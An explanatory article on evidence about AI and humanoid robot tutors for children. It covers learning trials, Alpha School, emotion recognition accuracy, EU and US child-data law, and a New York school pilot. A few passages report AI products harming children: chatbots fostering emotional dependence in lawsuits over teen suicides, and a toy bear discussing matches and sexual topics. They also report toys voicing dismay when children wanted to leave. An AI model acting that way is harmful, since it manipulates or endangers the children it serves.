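Most of these students were teenagers or adults, and evidence from them may not carry over to a six-year-old. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, an article on primary school mathematics, describes one study in which younger children got better at word problems with a system built on ChatGPT. It calls the result promising but too limited to generalize. Young children are still learning to judge their own understanding, so they are less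 likely to notice when a chatbot is wrong or when they haven't followed an explanation. Children must also be able to read and type to use a written chatbot, though speech would remove that obstacle.

Better language models won't necessarily fix this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of many studies, found no clear difference between students who used GPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable GPT-4. Its explanation, that ordinary coursework rarely needed the extra ability, still seems plausible even though today's models are far stronger.

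### Does AI make students think more deeply?

Melania Trump said that children with Plato would "predictably" develop deeper critical thinking and independent reasoning. Research on how students rely on AI gives good reason to doubt that these gains are predictable.

In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students different kinds of help with math practice, then tested them without any. Students with an ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on the test, KQED reported. Other students used a version programmed to give hints but not the answer. They solved 127% more practice problems than the students who worked alone and did about as well on the test.

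The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't produce a gain. The practice results also suggest that parents could see a child's homework improve dramatically with a robot tutor even if the child learned no more than they would have without it, or learned less.

Something similar seems to have happened on a much larger scale in China. In *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller report on a study of about 27,000 secondary students, which found that those who used AI spent less time on homework and got better marks for it, but did much worse on monthly tests and exams. Contractor and Reyes add that students who rushed through their homework accounted for most of the loss. AI users did as well on exams as other students when they spent as long on homework. Students chose how to use AI, so those who rushed may have been less interested in school to begin with. Still,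 the pattern fits the Turkish trial, which assigned AI use at random.

Contractor and Reyes tested how AI affects learning with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with or without AI. Students with access to AI did better on a test right afterwards, with an effect of 0.28, though some of them broke the rules during the test, which may have inflated the result a little. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the effect was 0.21, but the sample was too small to quite rule out chance.

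In the second session, everyone also wrote a new essay without AI. The assignments asked for critical thinking in the ordinary sense. A student might have had to compare the barriers to carbon capture, decide which was the most serious and defend the choice with evidence. Students who had used AI the week before wrote somewhat better essays, by 0.24, with the clearest difference in the use of evidence. This only weakly supports Melania Trump's forecast. A language model graded the essays, and the overall difference could again be due to chance. Students also wrote about a topic they had just studied, so the result doesn't show that they would reason better about anything else.

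The benefits also depended on how students used the AI. Those who mostly asked for explanations were still ahead on the test a week later. Those who had the AI write for them handed in excellent first essays but lost the advantage when they wrote alone. The second group was only about 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people, so this comparison would mean little without similar results elsewhere. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered students toward using AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Test scores rose in four of them. In one of the other two, written advice persuaded students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam results didn't improve.

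Adults have the same problem. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Contractor and Reyes, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. In a 2025 survey of 319 office professionals by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its work, while those more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't show what caused these differences.

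The research fits Melania Trump's January advice to schoolchildren, never to use AI "as a quick solution", much better than it fits her March forecast. Even if Plato required a child to attempt a problem before it helped, a child who wanted the answer could ask a chatbot on a phone.

### Would children have more free time?

Melania Trump also predicted that Plato would leave children more time for friends, sports and other interests. The Harvard result suggests that a good tutor can save students time, but the Chinese result suggests that saving time on homework can mean they learn less.

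Alpha School is a private chain whose adult "guides" don't teach conventional lessons. Students are supposed to finish their academic work in two hours with an app called TimeBack and spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as coding, business and public speaking. MacKenzie Price co-founded the first school in Austin, Texas, in 2014. The chain now has about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses, and its principal, the software billionaire Joe Liemandt, has put $1 billion into it.

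Alpha's tutor is more like knowledge tracing than a talking robot. Price says the company uses AI for "personalized lesson plans and assessments, not chatbots". Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, told Krudy and Miller that the system collects hundreds of data points on each student, such as whether a child pauses over a question or quickly guesses the answers to five in a row. Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher who saw the math program, said in Scientific American that it resembles established adaptive products such as IXL.

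Alpha School says on its website that its students learn twice as fast as their peers, rank in the top 1% nationally and complete a year of fifth-grade math in about 28 hours. Its evidence comes from MAP, a computer-based test that many American schools use to track students' growth during the year. The school has also published an analysis of its winter 2026 results, written by a language model, that describes them as "extraordinary by any national benchmark".

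Alpha's scores may well be real, but they don't show that the software caused them. Tuition at most campuses is $40,000 to $75,000 a year, so the students come mainly from wealthy families that care a lot about education. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American that such results may reflect "who's attending the school, not the experience of the kid attending". Alpha hasn't released the underlying data.

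Some of Alpha's internal figures have come out anyway. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that 42% of Alpha's students met the goal of learning twice as fast in both math and reading. About half missed the goal in math, and a fifth missed it in reading. A student can miss this ambitious goal and still do very well, for example by learning one and a half times as fast as usual. If half of the students really double their progress in math, most schools would be delighted with that result.

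The figures for weaker students are more relevant to a national program. Only about a fifth of Alpha's private school students started last fall in the bottom half nationally in math. Of those students, 37% were on target by winter. An adaptive tutor should help these children most, because an ordinary class is more likely to have moved on before they learned the material.

Independent results are available for two publicly funded schools that used Alpha's system, and the results are poor at both. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, compared the company's statements with state test results. At Texas Preparatory School in Austin, an Alpha leader told officials that 50% to 60% of students were passing. The state's figure was 21%, up from 19% the year before, while the share of students at grade level fell from 10% to zero. In Arizona, the only state known to have approved an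 Alpha charter school, the company predicted that 65% of students would be proficient in English and 60% in math after a year, but preliminary results were 28% and 10%.

These results show that Alpha's predictions were badly wrong, but not that its software made students do worse, because nobody knows how the same children would have done elsewhere. Texas Preparatory was at risk of closure before Alpha arrived, and the state shut it down during the partnership. A trial that assigned students or classes to the software by lottery would separate its effects from those of the school's circumstances. Alpha could now take part in one, since more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina use its platform. Churchill (2026), in *How Texas Helped a Private School Chain's AI Tool*, counts at least three public districts in Texas among the users.

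Even at Alpha, the software doesn't motivate children by itself. The guides' main job is to encourage students, and the private campuses also offer prizes for meeting goals. With a robot tutor at home, a parent would need to help motivate the child, or the robot would have to do it alone, perhaps by responding to the child's mood.

The lessons can also take more than two hours. Students who miss their benchmarks have to work longer, and some stayed up late trying to reach their targets, according to guides and parents Wired interviewed. A parent of one 13-year-old spoke of "stress and anxiety". Alpha disputes Wired's reporting. Houston's public school district is trying the software at two schools. Superintendent Mike Miles said students spent more time on it than planned and had less time for other activities, but he still wants AI in his schools.

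## Can a machine read a child's emotional state, and should it?

A machine can't yet read a child's feelings reliably, at least not from the face. Software can usually name the expression in a posed photograph, but five programs tested on videos of children reacting spontaneously did little better than guessing. Tutors that respond to mood have helped some students and slowed others down. Greater accuracy wouldn't settle whether a child should have a robot teacher at home, because one that read feelings well would also collect more intimate data, and the child might become attached to it more easily.

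### How an emotion-aware tutor works

An emotion-aware tutor starts by collecting signals. A camera can record the child's face and posture, a microphone the pitch and speed of the voice, and a keyboard the pauses and corrections in typing. The tutor can also use the child's words and record of right and wrong answers. A classifier trained on human-labeled examples turns these signals into a category such as "bored" or "frustrated". A rule or a language model then picks the teaching response, which could be a hint, an easier problem, a pause, encouragement or nothing.

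*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent design, a math tutor that runs on a language model and estimates the student's mood from their messages and a webcam. It classifies the mood as positive, neutral or negative, giving more weight to recent expressions. The system then instructs the language model to challenge the student if the mood is positive and to motivate them if it is negative.

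*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) tests another design, which measures movements of the facial muscles, translates them into phrases such as "moderately smiles", and adds these to a language model tutor's instructions. In 960 simulated conversations, the tutors' replies became more responsive to the student's expression without becoming less clear. However, an AI program played the student, and the faces came from volunteers who had imitated expressions on request. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can use information about a face, but it didn't test whether this helps a real child learn.

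### Which students did it help?

The best-known early system is AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser, Sidney D'Mello and their colleagues developed to teach physics, computer literacy and critical thinking through conversation. Around 2010 they tested a version that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the student's words, posture and face. It correctly told these three states and a neutral one apart about half the time, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. When it detected a problem, an animated tutor offered sympathy and blamed the material rather than the student.

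*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes the main trial, in which 84 learners had two half-hour sessions with either the emotion-aware version or the ordinary one. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotion-aware version in the second session, with a large effect size of about 0.7. Students who knew more never benefited, and the sympathy seems to have held them back in the first session. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible because encouragement can irritate someone who just wants to get on with the work.

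Other systems had similarly mixed results. One tracked students' eyes and told them to pay attention when they looked away. Students gave better answers to the harder questions, but those with low scholastic aptitude learned somewhat less. Another gave extra explanation when a student answered a physics question correctly but sounded unsure. Its students did only slightly better than the control groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors in detecting uncertainty were a large part of the reason the gain was so small.

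A tutor also has to decide which feelings need a response. D'Mello and colleagues argue that confusion can be useful, because students often come to understand a difficult idea by working through their confusion. A robot that stepped in whenever a student looked puzzled would give students fewer chances to do this.

### Why a face is weak evidence of a feeling

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed more than 1,000 studies of faces and emotions. They concluded that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, though this is more often than chance would predict, and that people also scowl when concentrating or confused. Software may detect a scowl correctly and still miss its psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

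Barrett and her colleagues later studied how famous actors portray emotions. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that the actors made many different faces for the same emotion, and that similar faces didn't reliably go with one emotion. If each emotion had its own expression, the actors should have scowled whenever they portrayed anger and not when they portrayed other emotions.

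*Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) points out that a student who smiles during a lesson may be enjoying the work or may be amused by something else. Its software therefore analyzes the student's surroundings as well as the face. Parents also rely on more than the face, because they know the child and usually know what just happened.

### How accurate is the software with children?

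Developers train most emotion recognition software on adult faces. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five such programs on children, with these results:

| Material | Correct answers by the five programs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Posed studio portraits | 66–96% | – |
| More varied portraits, ages 2 to 8 | 49–64% | Untrained adults: 66% |
| Spontaneous video, six emotions | 30–42% | Always answering "happy": 34% |

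The best programs scored almost as well as untrained adults on the varied portraits. But the correct answer for each portrait was the expression the child was supposed to show, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that software can recognize a feeling. The videos are closer to a real lesson, in which children move around and talk.

The programs were less accurate when a child's mouth was open, as it is much of the time when a child is answering a robot's questions. On the varied portraits, they averaged 69% accuracy when the mouth was closed and 46% when it was open. When they misread an open-mouthed face, they usually mistook its expression for surprise. The programs also did worse with South Asian children, though the collection included only ten. They did about equally well with Black and White children.

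Part of this is easy to fix. Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last step of each program, which assigns the label, using images of a small number of children. One program improved from 61% to 87% on the varied portraits, and 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain, but the improvement mostly disappeared on a different collection of children's photographs. A robot maker would therefore need examples of children like those the robot will work with, in similar rooms.

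General-purpose AI models have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process pictures as well as text, and the best got just over 60% of the faces right. Most models recognized happiness more than 80% of the time, but nearly all failed on contempt. Newer models may well do better, but no model can read a feeling from a face that doesn't show it.

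Autistic children's emotions may be especially hard to read, because their expressions can be unusual or may not match what they feel. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* cites an evaluation in which software had limited accuracy with autistic children. Many of these children might appreciate a patient tutor, so a robot tested only on other children could work poorly for some of the families most interested in it.

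Kar and colleagues measured how accurately their tutor, MathBuddy, labeled emotions in live tutoring by asking their 30 users to review their own conversations and correct its labels. The users were 15 to 55 years old, so the test included no young children. MathBuddy was right 60% of the time. It identified 98% of the negative moments but only 15% of the neutral ones, because its designers had set it to prefer any sign of emotion over neutrality, so 43% of its "negative" labels were wrong. The users still rated the emotion-aware version higher on average, so people may like a sympathetic tutor even when it often misjudges them.

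### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, if the feeling it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, for frustrated and calm moments alike, and a child is frustrated 10% of the time. In 1,000 moments:

- The child is frustrated in 100, and the detector raises an alarm in 80 of them.
- The child is calm in the other 900, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm in 180 of them.

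That makes 260 alarms, of which 80, or about 31%, are correct. The assumed 10% is realistic, since frustration made up about 13% of the observations in studies of students using AutoTutor. At that rate, 37% of the alarms would be correct.

How much a false alarm matters in a lesson depends on how the robot responds. If the robot asks whether the child would like a hint, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If it switches to easier problems, more than two-thirds of the switches would interrupt a child who was doing fine. If it reports to the parents, they would mostly read about frustration their child never felt.

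The child's answers to exercises can improve these odds. Suppose a child is frustrated 40% of the time after three mistakes in a row. About 73% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. So it makes sense to use the camera only when the answers already suggest trouble, but at that point the robot could offer help without looking at the child's face. It could also ask how the child feels, which doesn't require a camera, though children don't always know or tell the truth.

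Being watched may itself be harmful. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) cites studies in which university students said that AI monitoring made them uncomfortable and disrupted their learning. A young child might not mind, or might not understand that the robot is recording.

### Europe's ban and the family home

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. EU lawmakers doubted the science behind these systems and worried that students and workers could not easily refuse them.

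*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the ban broadly, applying it to public and private institutions, students of any age, and online as well as in-person teaching. But the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which here means physical or behavioral characteristics such as a face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. A school's software may therefore respond to a student who types "I hate this", but may not infer from a scowl that the student is angry. Detecting a smile is legal as long as the system doesn't use it to infer a feeling. A tutor like the one Feng and colleagues tested, which describes a face so that a language model can respond to the emotion, would probably be illegal in a European school.

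The exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, are narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and monitoring students' general well-being or stress doesn't qualify. The Commission also allows emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors, if it can't affect their grades.

The ban doesn't seem to cover a robot that a family buys for its own use. The Commission says a language-learning app with emotion recognition is legal outside an educational institution but illegal if an institution requires its students to use it. By the same logic, parents could buy Plato for their child, but a school couldn't assign it as homework with the emotion recognition switched on. The Dutch data protection authority considers distance learning covered too, so a child enrolled in an online school would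 probably be protected at home. It's less clear whether the ban covers parents who teach their own children, but the Commission describes institutions as normally accredited, which a family isn't.

Even outside schools and workplaces, the AI Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk," and makers will have to meet stricter requirements for it from December 2027. The Act doesn't protect children in the United States, which has no comparable federal ban.

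### Children's data in the United States

The main federal protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its rules in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* quotes one commissioner as saying the agency is "willing and eager" to enforce them.

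Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that a machine can use to recognize someone, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and faceprints. InfoLawGroup's *Little Data, Big Requirements* notes that the list is open-ended because the FTC introduced its examples with "such as". According to Mondaq's *COPPA's amended rule is now in full effect*, companies must include these identifiers when parents ask to see their child's data, and must get written security assurances from recipients before sharing the data.

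However, recognizing a child is different from judging the child's mood. The FTC had proposed to include "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" in its definition of biometric identifiers but dropped those words from the final rule, the National Law Review reported. A faceprint that lets a robot tell two siblings apart is clearly covered, but a note that one of them looked frustrated at 4:10 p.m. isn't a biometric identifier. The note would probably still count as personal information once the company linked it to the child's account. The original recording is also covered, since the rules have treated video and audio of a child as personal information since 2013.

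COPPA gives parents control, but it doesn't stop a company from inferring a child's emotions if the parents agree. Parents who have just bought a robot tutor are likely to agree, especially if the lessons work badly without the camera. The law also doesn't protect children 13 and older.

Consent doesn't prevent security failures either. In January 2026, security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could open about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with Bondu, an AI toy. The company fixed the flaw quickly. A similar failure in a robot that also stored video and guesses about children's moods would expose more.

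### The case for a patient listener

Research on anxiety gives some support to Melania Trump's description of Plato as "always patient, and always available." In one experiment, children showed fewer physical signs of anxiety when they read aloud to a robot than when they read to an adult. University of Cambridge researchers had a small humanoid ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their well-being, and some told it things they had left out of questionnaires. Adults may react similarly. In a 2014 study of 239 people, those who thought a computer alone was interviewing them were less afraid to open up than those who thought a person was operating it.

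This matters for teaching because a child who is ashamed of not understanding fractions may ask a machine a question they wouldn't ask in front of a class. The benefit doesn't require emotion recognition. It comes from the child's relief that nobody is judging them, which might lessen if they learned that the robot was assessing their every expression.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also treat anxiety. In a trial of 210 adults with mental health problems, those who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, improved more than those on a waiting list. But clinicians supervised the conversations and the participants were adults, so the result doesn't apply to an unsupervised robot in a child's bedroom.

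### When children confide in machines

Children readily treat a talking robot as someone who can keep a secret. In a 2012 experiment, Peter Kahn and colleagues introduced 90 children and teenagers to Robovie, a humanoid robot secretly controlled by people. After about 15 minutes, an adult ordered the robot into a closet while it objected. Most of the participants said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. The 15-year-olds were less likely to say so than the younger children.

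Teenagers now have much more capable companions on their phones. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. Almost three-quarters had used an AI companion at least once, and a third of users had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. But 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

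The worst cases involve young people in crisis. Character.AI let users chat with invented characters, including ones made by other users. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its characters and that the company had failed to protect him. Other families filed similar suits. Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases, though the settlements don't establish what caused any death.

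A case against OpenAI is closer to AI tutoring. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued the company in August 2025, four months after his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Whatever the courts decide, a child could start with lessons from a robot tutor and come to confide in it in the same way.

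Lawsuits concern the rare cases that end in tragedy, so they can't show how common harm is. A four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 adults, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, gives a better idea of ordinary use. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less. They chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

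Younger children encounter the same technology in toys. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had explained where to find matches and discussed sexual topics during testing. OpenAI cut off the bear's maker, and the company briefly stopped selling it. PIRG also found that some of the toys it tested expressed dismay when the tester wanted to leave. That may be the more relevant warning for a tutor, because a company can filter out dangerous topics and still design a robot that makes a child feel guilty for going out to play.

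Children who grow attached to a robot can also be hurt when it stops working. Moxie was an $800 robot that helped children aged 5 to 10 practice social skills. Its maker ran out of money in December 2024 and announced that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. The company later released software that let owners keep their robots running.

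### New rules for companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In November 2025 New York began requiring these chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person.

A broader California law took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Newsom signed the law on 13 October 2025 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the products were foreseeably capable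 of certain harms. He feared that the bill would lead to a total ban for young people.

The California law would probably apply to Plato. It covers systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, and a robot that remembered a child and responded to their moods would do all of that. But the law's reminders suit a teenager who chats late into the night better than a six-year-old with a half-hour lesson. The six-year-old would never reach the three-hour mark and might not understand what it means for the robot to be artificial.

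## Does a humanoid body help a child learn?

A robot's body seems to help a child learn a little at most. Across many small studies, people learned slightly more on average from a robot than from a program on a screen, but one of the largest trials with young children found no difference. The best results came from robots that worked beside a teacher. No published trial seems to have tested an adult-sized walking humanoid, like the one that accompanied Melania Trump, as a tutor.

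Trump's argument for the human shape was about places built for people, not about teaching. A tutor with a body might teach better than one on a screen, and a body shaped like a person's might teach better than some other body. Researchers have studied the first possibility far more than the second.

### What a body might add

A robot in the room can direct a child's attention. If it looks at a red block while saying the English word for it, the child can follow its gaze and work out what the word means. This is harder to do on a tablet. A robot can also act out a word such as "swim" with its arms. With good enough hands, it could sort counters or fold paper with the child. The robots usually used in research can't, so researchers often put the exercises on a tablet next to the robot.

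In a chapter for the OECD, the roboticist Tony Belpaeme adds that people pay more attention to a robot that is physically present, comply with it more and stay motivated longer, probably because the human brain responds strongly to social signals. In an experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, adults were more willing to throw textbooks in the trash when the robot that asked them was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. A child might finish more exercises for a robot in the room but also believe more of its mistakes.

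Some researchers have children teach the robot. Children have corrected a robot's handwriting, for example, which makes them think about what good handwriting looks like. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) reports that children remembered more when they taught a robot that behaved like a peer. An all-knowing Plato would be an odd choice of pupil, though it could pretend not to know things. The benefit may come mostly from teaching, in which case a cartoon character on a screen might work too.

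### What can go wrong

The same social behavior can distract children, who may watch the robot instead of the exercise. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which a robot with a lot of social behavior taught less effectively than one with none.

Excitement about a new robot also tends to fade quickly, so a short study may measure the effect of novelty. Education Next's *Robots Are Teaching Language Skills, But Are They Any Good?* summarizes a review of language-teaching robots that raised this possibility and found a much clearer effect on children's engagement and motivation than on what they learned.

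Speech recognition is a more basic problem. The software makes more mistakes with young children and with people speaking a foreign language, two groups that robot tutors are often meant to help. A tablet has the same weakness, but a child can tap an answer instead of saying it.

In *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, Sievers (2025) took Pepper, a 120-centimeter humanoid on wheels, to a ninth-grade biology class in Germany three times. Groups of four or five students talked with it for about 10 minutes, and the language model GPT-4 supplied its answers. Pepper often misheard the students or missed part of what they said, and it couldn't tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence. Students therefore had to speak loudly and without hesitating, which is hard to do while working out an answer. A quiz went much better, because the students only had to say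 whether a statement was true or false.

Some students asked why they shouldn't just use their phones, which would be quicker. Even so, 16 of the 18 called the robot a useful addition to their lessons, and the other two partly agreed. They also rated its competence at about 24 out of 30, even though it often broke down. Sievers didn't test what they learned, and such high ratings suggest that students' approval is a poor guide to how well a robot teaches.

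### Robots compared with screens

In 2012, Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues gave 100 adults a series of logic puzzles. Some got tailored advice from a robot in the room, some from a video of the robot and some from its voice alone, while others got random advice or none. People with the robot in the room improved their solving times the most. The robot was Keepon, a small yellow figure shaped like a snowman, with no arms or legs, so the result supports giving a robot tutor a body but does not show that the body should be humanlike.

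A trial closer to a child's lesson had a different result. In 2019 Paul Vogt and colleagues on the European project L2TOR published a study of 194 Dutch children aged about five or six. Over seven lessons, some learned English words from a small humanoid robot and a tablet, and others from the tablet alone. Both groups learned more than children who had no English lessons, but those with the robot learned no more than those with only the tablet, whether or not the robot used gestures. The tablet ran the exercises in both groups, so the robot may have had little to add. Still, the comparison is close to the choice a parent would face between buying a robot and using a tablet the family already owns.

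De Winter and colleagues combined 78 studies, with 4,819 participants, that compared a robot with something else. The average effect sizes were as follows:

| What the researchers compared | Average effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Robot or no lesson | 0.75 |
| Robot or an unrelated activity | 0.38 |
| Robot or a screen | 0.20 |
| Robot alone or a human teacher | −0.06 |
| Robot and teacher together or a human teacher | 0.88 |

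The first row mostly confirms that lessons work. The third row gives the best estimate of what a body adds, and 0.20 would be worth having if the body caused it. But in three of the four studies where robots beat screens by the most, the robot also gave more interactive feedback, for example by answering questions, so those children had a better program as well as a robot. *Supplementary data for the paper Social robots in education* (2024), the data page for an earlier version of the analysis, recommends changing only one thing at a time, such as the body.

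The averages should be treated as rough for other reasons too. De Winter and colleagues included studies without random assignment and weighted every study equally regardless of size. In some studies a hidden person controlled the robot, so the results may overstate what a robot can do by itself. The average effect was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 elsewhere, and the choice of comparison group didn't explain the gap. European papers also described robots less favorably. Researchers elsewhere may have built better robots or been more willing to publish favorable results.

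The search for studies ended in September 2024, so it missed most robots that run on recent language models. Better models should make both robots and tablet tutors much easier to talk to, so there is no obvious reason for the body's advantage to grow.

### With or without a teacher

The −0.06 in the table means that, on average, people learned about as much from a robot alone as from a human teacher. Learning that much from a robot would be a big improvement for a child who has no tutor. In one of the studies, a robot did better than human teachers at grammar drills, which the researchers attributed to its tireless consistency. This supports Melania Trump's point about patience, at least for drills.

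But a drill is a small part of teaching. De Winter and colleagues note that current robots often can't handle spontaneous questions or unexpected events, and that a person may have to step in when the conversation breaks down. At a poorly funded community school, students struggled with a robot's Western accent and relied on an adult to confirm what it had said. A family that bought a robot because nobody was free to help with homework would have no adult to do this.

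The largest effect, 0.88, came from robots that assisted a teacher. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the robot runs drills and quizzes while the teacher gives students more demanding help. The comparison is a little unfair, because one group had a teacher and a robot while the other had only a teacher. A teacher with a good tablet program might have done as well. The result fits Melania Trump's op-ed of 4 April better than her March speech, which left teachers out.

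### Reading aloud to a robot

The strongest recent evidence for a robot concerns anxiety. The New York Times mentioned this evidence in its report on the summit, which Jacobs quoted. Many children are nervous about reading aloud, so they concentrate on avoiding mistakes and may take in less of the story.

*Robotic reading companions can mitigate oral reading anxiety in children* (Wright, Vegesna and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 52 children aged 8 to 11 at two schools. Each child first read a passage alone as a baseline, then read two passages to Misty, a small tabletop robot, and two to a researcher. The order of robot and researcher varied between children. After each page, the robot or the researcher asked the child to repeat three words, usually ones the child had mispronounced.

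The researchers measured three physical signs of stress:

- **Voice:** A nervous voice shakes, which shows up as small irregularities in pitch called jitter. Jitter rose by 0.148 percentage points above the baseline with the researcher and fell by 0.021 points with the robot.
- **Heartbeat:** Stress changes the pattern of the intervals between heartbeats. A ratio that tends to rise with stress went up by 1.64 with the researcher and by 0.95 with the robot.
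- **Face:** Stress can warm the skin around the eyes. The researchers found no clear difference here, but they could use the measurements of only 35 children, and some had just climbed stairs or come from recess.

Two of the three signs suggest that the children were calmer with the robot. Of the 27 who stated a preference, 21 chose reading to the robot, four chose reading alone and two chose the person. Several said that the robot couldn't judge them or get angry. Others disliked it, including one who said, "It creeped me out".

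The children answered an average of 6.50 out of 10 comprehension questions correctly after reading to the robot and 6.14 after reading to the researcher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One session may be too short to improve reading. Neither listener told the children how to pronounce the words they got wrong, so the children could learn little from the corrections.

The human listener was also a researcher, and children might be calmer with a parent or a teacher they like. Wright and colleagues had no group that read to a tablet, so their study can't show that the robot's body made the difference. Jacobs pointed out that reading to a dog also relieves anxiety, so a listener can calm a child without looking human or knowing about literature.

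In 2018 Joseph Michaelis and Bilge Mutlu studied reading at home, where Plato would work, by lending some families a 13.5-inch robot named Minnie. Inverse's *With a Robot by Their Side, Kids Understand More* reports that the study followed 24 children aged 10 to 12 for two weeks of their summer vacation. Some read aloud to Minnie, and others read by themselves and followed a paper program. Minnie kept track of their place in the book and commented every few pages, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The children who read to Minnie ended up more motivated and understood more, but the study was small and compared a talking robot with a paper program. Home studies are still uncommon. *ELLA* (2026), which describes a robot that uses generative AI to help young children with language at home, notes that much of the earlier research took place in labs or classrooms.

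### The pilot in Salamanca, New York

In June 2026, about three months after the White House summit, the company Realbotix announced what it called the first deployment of a humanoid robot and an AI teacher's assistant in an American school district. The Salamanca district, which is small and mostly poor, is on the Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York. It paid $57,590 for the two products. *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026) gave the first detailed account of the plan.

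The robot, nicknamed Sally, has silicone skin and long brown hair. Its legs don't work, but it can move its upper body and face. It would sit in a high school classroom and answer questions about the material. Teachers who lost their place in a lesson could ask it what came next. Superintendent Mark Beehler also wanted students to learn how to maintain and troubleshoot the robot. He argued that it would bring new technology to students who now have to travel an hour or two to see any.

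The separate software, Optio, would do most of the tutoring. It shows an avatar of the robot on students' laptops, at school or at home, and can comment on photographs of homework, create lessons and translate into more than 100 languages. It also helps teachers plan lessons. The pilot was to start with a small group in AI and robotics courses. Realbotix planned to extend Optio to about 500 high school students in the fall. eWeek's *Students Meet $500K ChatGPT Robots in New Classroom AI Test* applied that figure to "a humanoid robot pilot".

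Accounts of what student data the system collects didn't quite match. The Salamanca City Central School District's *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center* said that it collects no personally identifiable information. But Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, told Manno that students would give the robot a personal code so it could continue an earlier conversation. The company later said that any information linked to students would stay encrypted and under the district's control, which implies that the system would hold some information of that kind.

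Parents objected to this use of data and to AI in general, and teachers feared the plan was a first step toward replacing them. Many people also objected to the manufacturer, Realbotix, whose sister company has a stake in the sex doll maker RealDoll. Realbotix says the businesses share no staff or products. NYSUT, the state teachers' union, defended human teachers with much the same arguments the national unions had used against Plato. Others welcomed the plan. State Senator George Borrello, who represents the area, said it could provide tutoring to students whose families can't afford it.

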